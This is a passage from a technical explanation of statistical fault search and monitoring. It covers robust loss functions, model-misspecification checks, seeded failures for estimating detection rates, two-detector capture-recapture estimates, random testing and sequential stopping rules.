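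Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss function, and use it to choose tests and interpret the results. Their most successful version gives less weight to observations far from what the searcher expected. In one problem, the searcher had to locate two signal sources from 30 measurements, some corrupted. In the example they show, the standard method failed to locate both sources, while the robust method succeeded. In the drug study, the robust method did worse than the standard one when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly.

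Giving outlying observations less weight is especially risky when failures are rare, because a genuine failure can look like a corrupted measurement. Barlas and colleagues use a weighting that gives an observation about a fifth of the maximum weight when it is five times the chosen width away from its expected value. An engineer should therefore save such observations and inspect them separately.

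A searcher can also choose some tests to expose a wrong model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes one score for this and another for robustness, in addition to the usual expected information gain. The checks below serve the same purpose with less mathematics.

### Testing the model against its own predictions

The engineer can add a "none of these" hypothesis to her list, like the debugging agent's "something else". In the bad power supply example, there were 15 alarms in 30 tests. If she had initially given "none of these" a 1% probability, and treated every alarm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in that case, the odds after those tests would be about a million to one in favour of "none of these" over component 17.

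Reserving even 10% of the probability for "none of these" takes only 0.15 bits from the listed hypotheses, about a quarter of what one pooled test yields. But "none of these" doesn't specify where the fault is, so once it becomes likely, someone has to think of new hypotheses.

Comparing predicted with observed signals takes even less effort, because the search has already calculated the predictions. If component 17 were faulty, the engineer should have seen about 27 alarms in 30 tests. The chance of 15 or fewer is about one in 28 million, so she should doubt the model however high the posterior is. When a search uses many different tests, she can add up their predicted alarm probabilities and compare the total with the number of alarms observed. This check can find errors only where the search has tested, so the straight-line model would have passed it.

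### Seeding known faults

A team can plant, or *seed*, known failures to measure the detection probability, which is often the least certain number in the model. Suppose a monitoring team hides 50 known failures among its records and the monitor flags 42 of them. The estimated detection probability is 84%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion is Wilson's:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

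With p = 0.84, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval for the detection probability runs from 71% to 92%. If the team has also reviewed all the other flags and confirmed 18 real failures, the best estimate of the true number is 18 / 0.84, or about 21, and the interval gives a range of about 20 to 25. This range ignores chance variation in how many of the real failures the monitor caught. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take about 200 seeded failures, each of which people have to write or collect and later remove.

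The calculation assumes that seeded failures are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier to find. People will probably seed the kinds of failure they designed the monitor to catch. If they copy past failures, they can only copy ones that somebody detected. Invented examples also tend to be clear-cut, and inserting them may leave traces such as an unusual format.

Suppose half the real failures resemble the seeded ones and the monitor catches 84% of them, while the other half are subtler and it catches only 30%. It then catches 57% of real failures overall, so 18 confirmed failures imply about 32 in total. Teams can reduce this bias by seeding failures that came from complaints or random reviews, or by asking people who don't know how the monitor works to write them. They should still treat the measured rate as a probable overestimate.

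### A second detector and a share of random tests

A second detector can show how many real failures the first one misses. Suppose detector A finds 60 failures and detector B finds 40, including 30 that A also found. A has found 30 of B's 40 failures, or 75%. If the detectors' misses are independent, A also catches 75% of all failures, so there are 60 / 0.75 = 80 in total. Together they have found 70, which leaves about 10 that both missed.

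This estimate is far too low if the detectors share weaknesses. Suppose there are 200 failures, half of them easy and half hard, and each detector catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each detector finds 90 failures, and 65 of these are found by both. The same calculation gives a total of about 125, which implies that the detectors missed about 10 failures, when they actually missed 85. The second detector should therefore use different evidence, such as network traffic if the first reads text. The team has to run it on the same records and review its flags, which can take as much work as the first detector did.

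Random tests protect against errors that affect which tests the search chooses. If the engineer chooses a tenth of her tests at random, the search takes at most about 11% longer, even if she learns nothing from them. 22 random tests have a 90% chance of reaching any given region that fills a tenth of the space. Random tests also give her a fair sample for comparing predictions with results.

### Stopping without fooling oneself

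The engineer also needs a rule for when to stop. By the rule of three, 300 requests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. This is valid if she decides on the 300 requests in advance. Suppose she instead restarts the count after every failure, without repairing anything, and stops when she gets 300 clean requests in a row. Even with a true failure rate of 1%, she will eventually get such a run, after about 1,900 requests on average.

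Posterior probabilities don't have this problem if the prior and observation model are correct. A searcher who stops when one hypothesis reaches 95% will be right at least 95% of the time, however often she checks. If the model is wrong, continuous checking gives her more chances to stop when the posterior is misleadingly high.

A running likelihood ratio requires fewer assumptions. The engineer starts with a score of 1 and, after each request, multiplies it by the probability of the result at a failure rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. Each clean request multiplies the score by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so she can check after every request and stop as soon as it does.

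With no failures, checking continuously takes 332 requests instead of 300. Each failure adds about 254 clean requests to the total. The guarantee still assumes that if the service is bad, every request has at least a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before it. If failures come in bursts, a bad service's score can reach 20 between bursts.
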